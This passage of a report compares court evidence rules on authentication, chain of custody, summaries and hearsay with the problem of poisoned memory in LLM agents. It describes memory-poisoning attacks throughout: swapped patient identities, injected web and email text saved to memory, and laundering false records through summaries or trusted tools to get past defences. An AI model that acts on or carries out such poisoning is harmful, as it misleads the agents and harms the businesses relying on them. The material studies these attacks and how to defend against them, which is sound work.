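Sunil, Sinha and colleagues re-examined the attack on a hospital-records agent in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026). They suspected that the original tests had made the attack too easy by starting with little in memory. They used smaller models and 50 versions of an attack that swapped one patient's identity for another's. In some tests they first stored six genuine records, two of which were about the patient under attack.

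| Genuine records in memory | Records retrieved per request | Success against GPT-4o-mini | Success against Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Genuine records about the same patient were closer to the later question, so they took most of the three places. When more places were available, the malicious records took some of them again. Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder in a real hospital system with millions of records. That seems right for a patient staff ask about every day. But the relevant records protected the agent, not the total number of records, so an attacker could choose a new patient, or a supplier with little history.

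The same researchers tried a defence in which a guard, running on the same model as the agent, scored each candidate record for trustworthiness before storage. With GPT-4o-mini, the guard rejected all 23 candidates, which kept the memory safe but left it empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 and gave each a perfect score of 1.0, although 54 of the 82 were malicious. Filtering the stored records by score later would have removed none of them. The researchers concluded that the scores measured the model's confidence, and they suggested checking claims about patient identities against a fixed database. Their result is a good reason not to let the model that produced a record decide how much to trust it.

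### Four routes into memory

In a June 2026 study, Dash and colleagues looked at attackers who can't talk to the agent and can only place text where it will read it, such as in a web page or an email. The researchers ran 3,240 test cases on two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. They identified four ways an agent writes to memory and measured how often malicious content got through.

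| Route into memory | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys an instruction to save something | 18–68% | 43–76% |
| The agent saves what seems useful, under a standing policy | 8–32% | 65–73% |
| The system condenses a long session into memory | 45% | 85% |
| The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure | Not available | 58% |

The ranges cover different types of attack on the same route. The agent probably saved Record B under a standing policy, when it judged that a supplier's new account was worth noting.

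Malicious content in memory changed what the agent did in a later session in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack, then averaging, gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. HERMES saves more readily and places its stored memory in the model's input at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves records only when the agent runs a search. HERMES's approach makes memory more useful but also easier to poison.

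Dash and colleagues tested four existing defences against malicious instructions. The best, PromptArmor, detected 84% of attacks that contained recognizable signs such as explicit commands, but only 43% of those that resembled ordinary facts or past experiences. Adapting it to memory attacks did not help. The researchers recommend, but did not test, recording each entry's source when it is written, so that a system can demote or quarantine records from untrusted sources.

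The success rates above include email, chat and web-browsing cases in which the researchers marked the malicious text as outside data and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. Warning the model therefore probably isn't enough unless the software also carries the label into memory and restricts what the agent may do with the record.

### The draft rule on AI fabrications

Courts have a related problem with deepfakes, convincing fabrications made with AI. A witness who recognizes the people in a video can authenticate it under Rule 901(a), but a deepfake may fool that witness as easily as anyone else. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) presents a paper arguing that the current rules rest on an unstated assumption that the people who judge authenticity can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough.

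The federal rules committee has a working draft of a new Rule 901(c), which Furman sets out in his report. A party that challenges an item as a product of generative AI would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was fabricated. Merely raising the possibility wouldn't be enough. If the challenger succeeded, the proponent would have to convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness who recognizes a face would ordinarily no longer suffice. The challenger would also have to give reasonable notice before trial, unless the court excused it.

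The draft would change the outcome of real cases. A federal court in Virginia accepted a witness's testimony as enough to authenticate a video, despite a credible claim that the video was a deepfake. A New York appeals court excluded a video as a deepfake, and a dissenting judge objected that the decision would make every party offering evidence disprove fabrication.

The committee decided in May 2026 not to publish the draft for comment yet. Of the 931 federal trial judges who answered a survey, only 15 had dealt with a deepfake challenge. Some committee members thought that courts could handle deepfakes as they have long handled forgeries, and one stressed that offering fabricated evidence is already a crime. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could meet the initial burden if good deepfakes are undetectable. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for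 the committee, replied that there could be other signs, such as the device a file came from or its place among other genuine items. But the Federal Public Defender on the committee wanted to publish the draft before deepfakes became common in court. A narrow majority of the surveyed judges who had never dealt with a deepfake challenge also favoured amending the rules.

The committee planned to consult technical experts and trial lawyers in the autumn. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, the October symposium was to consider whether the draft was needed at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

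The draft requires evidence from the challenger partly because a challenge that needed none would be easy to abuse. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss a real recording as one of them. Lawyers call this the "liar's dividend". *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that new guidance for Canadian judges warns about both this and the danger of accepting fakes. The guidance cites an Ontario court that accepted that deepfake technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. Similarly, the defence in *Amyda* failed because the lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had altered the video in that case.

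### Who would challenge a memory record

A two-step burden makes sense in court because the opponent is there to take the first step. The opponent sees the evidence, knows the facts and has a strong reason to object. When the purchasing agent retrieves record B, it acts as both proponent and fact-finder, and it has no opponent. Delmar would object if it saw the note, but it doesn't know the note exists, and the manufacturer would find out only after the money had gone.

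A developer could appoint a challenger, such as a second model that looks for reasons to doubt each record. If it relied only on signs of fabrication in the text, it would miss many false records, as Aegis's screen and PromptArmor did. Capra's reply to Shapiro suggests that it would do better to use the record's origin label and check whether the record fits with others. Record B came from an outside email and conflicts with the account the company has paid before. Those two facts together should be enough to require an answer.

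Anyone challenging a record should still have to offer some initial support, because an attacker can also profit from false challenges. A thief might email the agent to say that Delmar's bank details are fraudulent. If an unsupported claim could suspend a record, the thief could disable the correct account number and then offer another. A challenge should therefore follow the same trust rule as any other record, so that an unverified email can prompt a check but can't remove a confirmed record.

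For actions that are hard to reverse, it would be safer to require proof every time, without waiting for a challenge. The payment software could refuse any new account until someone other than the agent had confirmed it. Courts avoid this rule because proving every exhibit genuine would take too much time, but a company's suppliers rarely change banks, so there would be few accounts to confirm. The draft's "more likely than not" would also be too weak a standard for releasing money. If there were a 60% chance that record B was genuine, paying an $18,400 invoice to the new account would mean an expected loss of 0.4 × $18,400 = $7,360, which a telephone call could prevent.

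## Chain of custody, originals and summaries

Evidence can be altered or mixed up with something else after the police collect it and before a jury sees it. A chain of custody is the account of who held the item during that time and what they did to it. FLETC's *Laying Foundations for Evidence*, a talk from the US government's training center for federal police, distinguishes this account from the tag on the evidence bag, which shows who found the item, when and where. The chain of custody shows where the item has been since, in case someone claims that it isn't what the officer found.

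The origin label on a memory record is like the tag on a piece of evidence. It can't show what happened to the record after it was stored, and a memory system may rewrite the same record many times.

### Interchangeable items and missing links

According to the encyclopedia entry *Chain of Custody*, a complete chain needs testimony that the item is what the party claims, that each holder kept it continuously, and that its condition stayed substantially the same while they held it. Courts ask for this mainly when items are interchangeable. A detective can recognize a pistol by its serial number, but one bag of white powder looks like another, so only an account of its movements can connect the powder in court to the defendant's pocket. UNC School of Government's *Real Evidence*, a guide to North Carolina law, adds that a chain may be necessary when an item matters only because of a test result.

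Memory records are more like the powder than the pistol, because their wording doesn't show who wrote them. Record C in the purchasing agent's memory reads "Delmar Fittings is approved for rush orders", and any employee, agent or thief could have typed that.

In 1982, a federal appeals court considered how much a gap in the chain of custody matters. A fishing trawler carrying marijuana had broken down off Virginia and sunk while the Coast Guard was trying to tow it. Quimbee's case summary, *United States v. Howard-Arias*, recounts that the Coast Guard recovered about 240 bales and handed them to federal drug agents in port. Edmundo Howard-Arias argued that prosecutors had not shown a continuous chain of custody for the bales. The court rejected his argument in *United States v. Howard-Arias* (Sprouse, 1982). A later court, in a passage reprinted by the legal research service Alexi, explained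 that a break in the chain does not necessarily keep an item out, and that the judge asks whether it is improbable that someone exchanged the item or tampered with it.

A possible break in the chain of custody usually affects an item's weight rather than its admissibility, as the court held in *U.S. v. White*. The jury can hear about the gap and decide how much it matters. If courts excluded every item that could theoretically have been tampered with, little physical evidence would reach a jury.

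A gap in the history of an agent's memory record should also lower trust in the record without automatically barring it. But tampering is easier to rule out for bales than for text. Replacing 240 bales unnoticed would take a truck and several people, while anyone with write access to a database can replace a sentence in seconds. A gap in a memory record's history therefore deserves more suspicion than one in the bales' history, especially before a payment.

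The requirement that an item stay in substantially the same condition depends on what a party wants to prove with it. A textbook chapter, also called *Real Evidence*, describes a case in which a rape victim identified the trousers she had worn. The court admitted them even though they had been washed, because the washing did not affect their value as evidence. If the prosecution had wanted to prove there was blood on them, the washing would have mattered a great deal. Similarly, correcting a spelling mistake in record C would be harmless, but removing an expiry date could change whether the agent may place an order.

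### American Express and its own computer

The best-known American decision on custody of stored data concerns credit card bills. Vee Vinhnee filed for bankruptcy in 2003, and American Express asked the court to rule that he still had to pay $41,597.63 of his debt. Vinhnee did not come to the trial, but the company still lost because the judge would not admit its monthly statements.

An American Express employee testified that the computer was "highly accurate" and couldn't change numbers, but didn't know its model or what kind of software it ran. The judge let the company submit a written declaration after the trial. Its author named the machines and programs and called them reliable, but didn't give a job title or describe any training. The judge found this inadequate too, and added that the company would have won one of its two claims if the statements had been in evidence.

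*In re Vee Vinhnee* (Klein, 2005) upheld the decision on appeal. The party offering a stored record must show that the record retrieved is the same as the one put in the file. For this purpose, how the company kept the record matters more than how it created it. Knowing the computer's make does little to show this, so the panel listed controls that the declaration should have described, each of which has an equivalent in an agent's memory.

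| Control in *Vinhnee* | Question about an agent's memory |
|---|---|
| Access to the database | Which agents and people can add or edit records? |
| Access to the programs | Who can change the prompt or model that consolidates records? |
| Logging of changes | Does the log keep the old wording and name the editor? |
| Backups | Is there a copy from before a suspected attack? |
| Audits | Does anyone compare stored records with an independent copy? |

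Access to the programs is easy to overlook. Someone who changes the consolidation prompt can alter thousands of records without ever opening the database.

In *New Rules for Electronic Records?*, Axelrod (2006) described the decision as stricter than the prevailing standard. The decision binds, at most, bankruptcy courts in the western states of the Ninth Circuit. But the panel's list is useful to developers of agent memory, who can build the controls in advance.

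### When a court accepts a copy or a summary

The preference for originals (Rule 1002) doesn't apply to an event just because a document records it, so a witness who saw a payment can describe it without producing the receipt. Rule 1003 allows a duplicate unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using the copy would be unfair. A committee note printed with the *Rules of Evidence* shows that Congress expected judges to find such a question readily.

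A duplicate has to reproduce the original accurately, by a process such as photocopying or electronic copying. An email that an agent saves word for word could qualify, but a language model's paraphrase of it could not.

Rule 1004 allows other evidence of a document's content, such as a witness's recollection, in four situations. The main one is that all the originals are lost or destroyed, and not through bad faith by the party offering the evidence. The others are that no court order can obtain the original, that the opponent has it and fails to produce it despite notice, or that the document concerns only a side issue.

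Summaries have their own rule, because nobody can read 50,000 invoices to a jury. The original drafters' note, reprinted in *Fed. R. Evid. 1006*, calls summaries the only practicable way to present such material. The current text took effect on December 1, 2024. As printed by the House Judiciary Committee, it lets a court admit a summary, chart or calculation under these conditions:

1. It is offered to prove the content of writings, recordings or photographs that are voluminous.
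2. The court cannot conveniently examine them.
3. The underlying material is itself admissible, whether or not anyone has introduced it.
4. The other parties can examine or copy the originals or duplicates at a reasonable time and place.

The amendment also clarified that such a summary is itself evidence, according to a memorandum from the U.S. Courts. A chart that only helps the jury understand other evidence falls under Rule 107. Jurors can rely on a Rule 1006 summary without seeing the invoices, so the main protection against a bad summary is the opponent's access to the invoices. Under the third condition, a party can't make inadmissible material admissible by summarizing it. This matters for agents too, because an agent that summarizes an untrusted email may produce a note that looks trustworthy.

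### Keeping the history of something meant to change

Custody rules are for items that should stay the same, but memory systems are designed to change records when they consolidate them. A hash can show that nobody has altered record C since another agent wrote it, but not whether that agent summarized the approval correctly.

Courts deal with a similar problem when a laboratory tests drugs. In FLETC's example, the officer testifies about finding and storing the drugs, and the laboratory's report or analyst covers the test. The chain of custody accounts for the drugs until they reach the laboratory, but someone has to explain separately how the laboratory drew its conclusion from the sample. A consolidated memory record also needs separate accounts of how it was stored and how it was derived.

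A derivation graph can supply part of the second account. It has an entry for each source and record, and links each record to the material behind it. If a manager withdraws an approval, software can follow the links to find every summary based on it. When the software records the links itself, a link shows that the model had the source in its input when it wrote the record, but not that the source supports the record. Wang and colleagues' survey of agent traces treats a claim that derives from a source but isn't supported by it as a distinct kind of hallucination.

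A hash-chained log protects the history against later changes. Each entry's hash covers the previous hash as well as the new entry:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

where eₙ is the new entry and H is the function that computes the hash. If someone edits entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An auditor who saved a later hash somewhere else will notice the mismatch. Without an outside copy, an attacker who controls the log can recompute all the hashes, or delete the most recent entries. The chain also can't show that an entry was true when the system made it, or that the system logged everything. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that few of the systems they surveyed reported tamper-evident logs at all.

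### Calculating trust from a record's ancestors

The research system in *MAP-Graph* uses a derivation graph to calculate how far to trust a record. It multiplies six factors and limits the result to between 0 and 1:

ρ = S · I · F · P · V · A

Suppose another agent wrote record C after reading a purchasing manager's approval with a trust value of 0.90. In a second version, that agent also read an outside email with a trust value of 0.40. Both trust values are invented, and the other numbers follow from the system's published constants.

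| Factor | How the system sets it | Approval only | Approval and email |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, source trust | The lowest trust value among the sources | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| I, integrity | 1, multiplied by 0.25 if any ancestor is untrusted or poisoned, 0.45 if any is private and 0.15 if any is revoked | 1 | 0.25 |
| F, transformation | 1 minus 0.10 for a summary and 0.03 for a record derived from another | 0.87 | 0.87 |
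| P, permission | 1 if the agent may read the record, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
| V, verification | 1 plus 0.05 for each highly trusted ancestor, up to 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| A, writer reliability | 0.95 by default | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| ρ, trust | The product | 0.78 | 0.09 |

A record needs a trust score of at least 0.30 to be used in answering a question, 0.60 for most actions and 0.85 for high-risk ones. If the approval were record C's only source, the system could use the record to place an ordinary order, but would ask a person about a high-risk one. If the record also drew on the email, the system could not use it even to answer a question.

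However, the defaults score a record too high when its source is missing. If the graph shows no source, S is 0.80 and there is no verification bonus. Record C would then get 0.80 × 0.87 × 0.95 = 0.66, enough for an ordinary order. So a record that has lost its connection to an untrusted email scores far higher than one that has kept it. In court, a missing foundation counts against the party offering the evidence. A memory system should likewise give a record with no known source a low value.

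In a test of 2,700 invented workplace tasks, MAP-Graph never approved a forbidden action because of a poisoned record. A comparison system that read each record's own labels but did not trace the earlier records it came from failed in 36% of the poisoned tasks. MAP-Graph chose exactly the right response, such as blocking or asking, in only 73% of all tasks. The test supplied the trust labels, simulated the actions, and gave the system a fresh memory for each task. It therefore shows that following accurate links helps within a task, but not whether the links would survive months of consolidation.

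### Louck's case for fixing authority at the start

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that even a derivation graph may not be enough. The concern is a record's authority, meaning its power to justify an action such as a payment. The argument runs as follows:

1. A defence has to base a record's authority on some property of the record.
2. Existing defences mostly use its content or its derivation links.
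3. An attacker can change both without the consent of anyone trusted.
4. A defence is unsound if an attacker can raise a record's authority in this way.
5. An attacker can't change which channel the content first arrived through, provided that trusted software identifies the channel and labels the content at the moment of writing.

Louck concludes that the software must tie a record's authority to its origin when it writes the record, and that anything derived from untrusted content must remain untrusted.

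Premise 3 rests on three forms of laundering. In the first, the agent summarizes a thief's email in its own words, and the link to the email is lost. In the second, an attacker gets a trusted tool to repeat information the attacker supplied. If a thief enters an account number in a supplier portal, the company's lookup tool will return it, and the record's link to the trusted tool will be real. In the third, an attacker plants several records that agree with one another, because some systems count copies as independent support.

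Louck calls a defence malleable if, for some record x,

D(τ(x)) > D(x)

where D is the authority that the defence assigns and τ is any combination of these changes. A defence is non-malleable if laundering can never raise authority.

The obvious objection to premise 3 is that a stricter graph could refuse any record whose ancestry is unclear. When Louck tested this on three models, the success rate of attacks through self-summaries fell from 78% to 0%, but attacks through trusted tools still succeeded 74% of the time. The stricter system also blocked every legitimate action that depended on a record with unclear ancestry.

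Louck's system, TMA-NM, still has to follow content from one record to the next. It applies a trust rule like Biba's to both records and tool output. It differs from the graphs Louck criticizes mainly in that the software applies this rule at every step, without asking a model afterwards which source mattered. Louck accepts that a derivation system with labels that attackers cannot raise would be an instance of the same design. The argument therefore applies to derivation graphs whose links can disappear or stop at a trusted tool, not to derivation graphs in general.

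An untrusted record can gain authority in TMA-NM only if two independent trusted sources confirm its value or a user authorizes the specific action. The authorization covers the payee and the amount and works only once, so an attacker can't swap the account number after the user approves.

### What the machine-checked proof assumes

Louck wrote a formal model of memory and used a program to examine every state the model could reach. With three memory slots, up to two sessions and a requirement of two confirming sources, the origin-bound design had 3,270 states. An untrusted record did not cause an action without confirmation or authorization in any of them. The program found violations when the defence relied on content or on links that laundering could break, and when the model had no labels from the time of writing. The program also checked that each step preserves the safety property,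 but Louck extended that result to any number of records by hand.

The proof covers only the model, which assumes that the software labels every channel correctly, that the confirming sources are truly independent, and that the attacker can't forge the labels, break the cryptography or control the user's authorization. In a real system, the software must identify which stored value the agent used for the payment. That is hard if the agent pieces an account number together from several fragments, and Louck leaves a full solution to future work.

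On eight models, attacks using the three forms of laundering succeeded 68% of the time with no defence, 47% with a defence based on derivation links and 0% with TMA-NM. TMA-NM allowed every legitimate action that had two trusted confirmations and sent the other legitimate actions to the user, which might often delay a real purchasing department. It protects only actions, so an untrusted record could still distort an answer.

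In a smaller test using the Mem0 framework, attacks succeeded in half of the undefended runs and in none of those defended by TMA-NM, even though Mem0 kept rewriting the records. The defence stored its labels in a separate log that Mem0 could not change. This is good evidence that a record's text can change while its origin stays fixed.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes another working system, which cryptographically protects each record's trust label, keeps the label across sessions and traces records that the agent derived from others. The agent can still use an untrusted record, but the system blocks sensitive actions whose justification traces back to one. In its designers' tests, no attack succeeded on any of three simulated workloads, and the system added less than a millisecond to each operation.

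Other researchers' simplified versions of MemLineage did worse. The adaptation in the MAP-Graph tests let through 22% of attacks, and the defence Louck modelled on MemLineage let through the 47% mentioned above. All three teams reported zero successful attacks for their own design in their main tests. An independent comparison of the complete systems would be more informative than these rankings.

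### Citations that leave out the evidence

Links also have to lead to enough of the history. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) used a method they call DerivAudit to audit 400 memories that two systems had written from long conversations. For each memory, they first looked only at the passages the writer had cited. They then added up to 12 passages that a keyword search found elsewhere in the conversation, none from after the memory was created.

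The citations alone did not adequately support 42.5% of memories in one set of conversations and 51.0% in the other. The wider search found support for about 60% of these, leaving roughly 17% and 21% of all memories without adequate support, though it may have missed some evidence. Two models judged whether each memory had support, with a blinded review when they disagreed. People who checked a sample agreed with 96% of the labels.

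A system that rejected every memory with incomplete citations would throw away many good ones. Rule 1006 avoids this problem by giving the opponent the underlying records, not just the pages the summary's author chose to cite. An agent should likewise be able to search the surrounding history when a citation seems incomplete.

Liu and Zhao asked three models to decide which memories to store. Giving the models more evidence did not make them good at catching bad memories. When Gemma could see the wider history, it kept 95.5% of the valid memories with incomplete citations, up from 58.0%, but it also accepted 76.9% of unsupported memories, up from 66.7%. Llama also became more lenient, while Qwen became slightly stricter.

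Part of the difficulty is that a memory can combine several facts. The statement that a user moved to Boston because of a new job requires evidence of the move, the job and the connection between them. A model may find evidence of the first two and not notice that the third is missing. When the researchers replaced such plausible passages with irrelevant ones, acceptance of invalid memories fell from 65–88% to 0–10%.

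Developers can't assume that breaking a memory into more checks makes a memory system more accurate. In one experiment, researchers added four further details to check, all of them true, without changing the memory or its evidence. Gemma's acceptance of valid memories fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's barely changed.

Another approach is to keep the originals and summarize less. *MemMachine* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that stores each message in full, with its author and time. The system splits messages into sentences for searching and links each sentence to its original message. When a message matches a query, the system also retrieves the message before it and the two after it. This could recover a condition stated in the next message, which a citation to the matching message alone would miss.

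MemMachine keeps full messages, yet it used about 80% fewer input tokens than Mem0 in its designers' comparison, so keeping full messages doesn't have to mean sending more text to the model. MemMachine still uses summaries too, extracting preferences and other facts into a separate user profile.

### Testing record C

A court would probably want more than record C as proof that Delmar has approval for rush orders. If a manager gave the approval in writing, the record is a paraphrase of that document, and Rule 1002 calls for the original or a duplicate. Rule 1006 wouldn't help, because a one-page approval is not voluminous and the court could easily read it.

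Now suppose no such document exists. The other agent may have read one message saying that Delmar is an approved supplier and another saying that Delmar offers rush delivery. Both are correct, but neither shows that the company approved Delmar for rush orders. A derivation graph would link record C to two genuine messages, and MAP-Graph might give the record a high trust value. Someone would find the mistake only by reading the messages and checking whether they show that approval.

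The purchasing agent should therefore use record C to find the approval and read it before ordering the valves. The approval might let Delmar fill rush orders only up to $5,000 and only until June 30. If the record has no link to the approval, the agent should ask the purchasing manager. If the company has lost the approval innocently, Rule 1004 suggests that the agent could still consider the record, but a rush order is a good reason to call the manager.

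### A summary must lead back to its source

These rules and experiments support a general requirement that a summary in memory link back to its source. The software that wrote the record should supply the link, which should stay attached through later rewriting. The summary should have no more authority than its sources, just as Rule 1006 requires the underlying documents to be admissible. Before a consequential action, the agent or a separate checker should be able to open those sources and search the history around them. For a low-risk answer, the summary alone is often enough.

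This takes more storage, because the system must keep the original messages and a growing log. Louck suggests replacing old log entries with periodic checkpoints, each containing a hash that covers many entries. A smaller graph may also be enough. MAP-Graph cut the exported graph from about 247 links to 71, and task success fell by only 0.63 percentage points.

Privacy is a harder problem, since an agent may have permission to read a summary but not its source. MAP-Graph gives a derived record only the permissions that all its sources share. If purchasing and accounts can read one source, and purchasing and legal can read another, only purchasing can read the summary. This prevents leaks, but it can leave a summary of many private sources readable by almost nobody. When the designers removed the permission filter, task success rose from 94.96% to 96.00%, but every unauthorized attempt to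 read a record succeeded. A safer compromise would be to have a checker with access to the source tell the agent only whether the source supports the order.

Deletion conflicts with both the log and the links. Removing an entry from a hash-chained log breaks the chain, so the system should keep personal information outside the log and store only a hash there. The hash can still reveal a short item such as a phone number, because an attacker can hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, and the system can delete that value along with the information.

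The summaries remain, however, and may repeat what the person asked the company to erase. A derivation graph makes them easier to find. MAP-Graph marks the descendants of a revoked source and keeps them for audit, which is sensible after an attack but doesn't satisfy a request for erasure. The system would have to delete those summaries or replace them with new ones written from the remaining sources.

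## Hearsay and what it becomes in memory

Even if the purchasing agent could show that another agent wrote record C, "Delmar Fittings is approved for rush orders", and that nobody has changed the record since, it would still be taking the other agent's word for the approval. Courts distrust such evidence and exclude much of it as hearsay.

*Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)* defines hearsay in Rule 801. A statement is hearsay if the person who made it, called the declarant, did not make it while testifying at the current trial or hearing, and a party offers it "to prove the truth of the matter asserted". A statement can be a spoken or written assertion, or conduct that the person intends as an assertion, such as pointing at a suspect.

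A witness's own earlier words can be hearsay too. If a driver reads out an old entry from their own diary to prove that a traffic light was red, the entry is hearsay. Rule 801(d) exempts some earlier statements by witnesses whom the other side can question. It also exempts a party's own statements when the opposing party offers them as evidence.

An agent's notes from past sessions are like the diary. They aren't technically hearsay, because under the rule only a person can make a "statement", and courts treat machine output separately. But the reasons behind the rule still apply, because the agent can't question the session that wrote them about what it saw or meant.

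### Four ways a statement can mislead

Tribe (1974) drew those reasons as a triangle in *Triangulating Hearsay*. The lower left corner is what the declarant said or did, the top is what the declarant believed, and the lower right corner is the event. Anyone who uses a statement to prove an event has to infer the belief from the words and then the event from the belief. Each inference can go wrong in two ways. Suppose a warehouse worker writes, "The Delmar valves are fine."

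| Step | Danger | How the message could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| From the words to the belief | Ambiguity | "Fine" may mean only that the box arrived undamaged |
| From the words to the belief | Insincerity | The worker forgot to test the valves and doesn't want to admit it |
| From the belief to the event | Faulty memory | The worker is thinking of last month's delivery |
| From the belief to the event | Misperception | The worker tested valves from another supplier's box |

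If the worker testified, they would be under oath, a lawyer could ask about all four, and the jury could watch them answer. None of these checks is possible when the court has only the message.

Conduct can raise the same problem. In 1971 James Schlesinger, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, announced that he would take his wife and daughters to the site of a nuclear test in Alaska. Tribe points out that the trip is evidence of the test's safety only because it suggests that Schlesinger believed the test was safe. Schlesinger could have been wrong, Tribe adds, and he may have been pretending to be confident, since he apparently wanted to calm public fears.

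An agent can make the same mistake with stored experiences. If its memory shows that a manager always buys from Delmar, it may conclude that Delmar is reliable. That conclusion depends on what the manager believes about Delmar and whether the manager is right.

### Hearsay within hearsay

At Walter Raleigh's trial for treason in 1603, a boat pilot named Dyer testified that a man in Lisbon had told him that Raleigh and Lord Cobham would cut the king's throat. The main evidence was a confession by Cobham, whom the Crown was holding nearby but refused to bring to court. The jury convicted Raleigh in less than fifteen minutes. *Testing Tribe's Triangle* (Sevier, 2015) begins with this trial and explains that hearsay involves two triangles, one for the witness in court and one for the declarant, the person whose statement the witness repeats. Questioning Dyer could show whether he remembered the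 conversation correctly, but not whether the man in Lisbon knew anything about a plot.

Statements often pass through more than two people. A police report that quotes a bystander contains both the officer's statement and the bystander's. Under Rule 805, a court can admit both only if each qualifies under an exception to the hearsay rule, so an exception that covers the officer's report doesn't automatically cover the bystander's remark.

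Errors also add up along a chain. If each of three people passes on a message correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the message arrives intact about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Rule 805 is stricter than this arithmetic because it requires every layer to be justified separately, so a very reliable layer can't make up for one that has no justification.

Record C has at least two layers, the purchasing manager's original writing and the other agent's summary of it. If the summarizing agent worked from a colleague's account of the manager's decision, there are three. The record doesn't show how many layers it has, so the purchasing agent can't check them one by one.

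### Statements that matter because someone made them

A statement isn't hearsay if it matters simply because somebody made it. If an agent remembers that the user asked for an aisle seat, the request itself is the reason to book one, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether the user was honest or observed anything accurately.

The user's request raises no hearsay problem, but the agent still has to trust its record that the user made it. If the agent misheard the request or mixed up two users, the booking will be wrong.

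The test depends on what the agent wants to do with a record, as these examples show.

| Record | Use | Is the agent relying on someone's word for a fact? |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for an aisle seat | Booking the seat | No, because the request is the reason to act |
| The manager told the agent to ask before spending over $5,000 | Deciding whether to ask | No, because the instruction counts once the manager gives it |
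| A colleague wrote that the Leeds office has moved | Sending a parcel | Yes |
| Record B, the note about Delmar's new account | Telephoning Delmar | No, because such an email is a reason to check even if it is false |
| Record B | Sending the money | Yes |
| Record C, the approval for rush orders | Ordering the valves | Yes, for the other agent's report that someone gave the approval |
| Record D, the lesson that skipping the second quotation was fine | Skipping it again | Yes, for the agent's own earlier judgment |

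Record C is only partly hearsay. When a manager with the authority to approve a supplier says it is approved, those words are the approval, so they would not be hearsay on the question of whether Delmar has approval. The other agent's report that the manager said them is the hearsay part. Record A, the accounting entry, also asserts a fact, but courts have separate rules for routine business records.

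Memory systems can confuse the two kinds of use. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes an email that asked two people, Lynn and Steve, whether the logistics department could build a report. From this email, a language model wrote the memory that Lynn works with Steve in logistics. The email's question asserted nothing about where they work, so the model turned a harmless request into a false fact.

People also have trouble with this distinction. Sevier's review of the research describes jurors as unskilled at using hearsay for a limited purpose, such as showing a witness's state of mind. That casts doubt on the assumption behind Rule 105 and is another reason to let software enforce the limit on record B.

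### Whether jurors overvalue hearsay

Defenders of the hearsay rule usually argue that jurors would give secondhand evidence too much weight because they hadn't seen the declarant questioned. Psychologists have tested this claim since the early 1990s, mostly by giving volunteers an invented case.

In 1991 Landsman and Rakos varied how confident a hearsay witness was and how well the declarant had been able to see the crime. The effects on verdicts were complex, but Sevier reports that the mock jurors' reactions followed the strength of the hearsay. In 1992 Kovera, Park and Penrod used people's actual memories. Graduate students acted as eyewitnesses to a possible crime and described it to listeners after a short or long delay. The listeners repeated the account after another delay, and mock jurors rated how persuasive the eyewitnesses and the listeners were. Sevier cites this study among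 those in which an eyewitness influenced jurors more than the same information heard secondhand.

In *Evidence-Based Hearsay*, Sevier (2023) repeated the basic test with 156 people recruited online. They read about a man who jumped behind the counter of a shop and stole about $300. The police had blurry footage and had arrested someone nearby wearing the same kind of blue ski cap. An employee who saw the theft had identified the defendant, but only some participants read that this employee testified.

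| Who gave the employee's account in court | Average rating of its strength, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| The employee | 4.09 |
| The manager, who heard it from the employee | 3.23 |
| The owner, who heard it from the manager | 2.88 |
| The owner's business partner, who heard it from the owner | 2.15 |

Participants also thought the defendant less likely to be guilty when the account was hearsay, though the difference was smaller (4.85 versus 5.42). In a second experiment, with 118 people, the court heard a customer's identification of a thief from the operator who had taken the customer's emergency call. Participants gave it less weight than live testimony even when the customer had died, and less still when the prosecutor had kept the customer out of court to avoid cross-examination.

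These results are evidence that people don't take hearsay at face value. They don't show that jurors discount it by the right amount, because nobody knows what the right amount is. Jurors also miss some problems. For example, if an interviewer draws an accusation out of a child with leading questions and later describes it as spontaneous, jurors may not realize how much the retelling has left out.

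Sevier concludes that the rule makes more sense as a way to let people face their accusers. In an earlier study, 79% of participants said they were unhappy with a trial based on hearsay because it was unfair to the defendant. Fairness to the accused could matter when a memory record accuses a supplier of fraud, but it matters little for records about aisle seats or delivery addresses, where the main concern is whether the agent gets the facts right.

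The people in these experiments knew who had seen the theft and how many others had passed the story along. An agent can discount hearsay as they did only if its memory keeps that information.

### A remark that became a clearance

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested what happens when memory loses it. In the June study, an agent controlled access to files and could grant a request, deny it or escalate it to a person. Clearance had four levels (viewer, editor, admin and owner), and Alice, an employee, was a viewer. In an earlier conversation, however, a user had mentioned in passing that Alice had become an admin.

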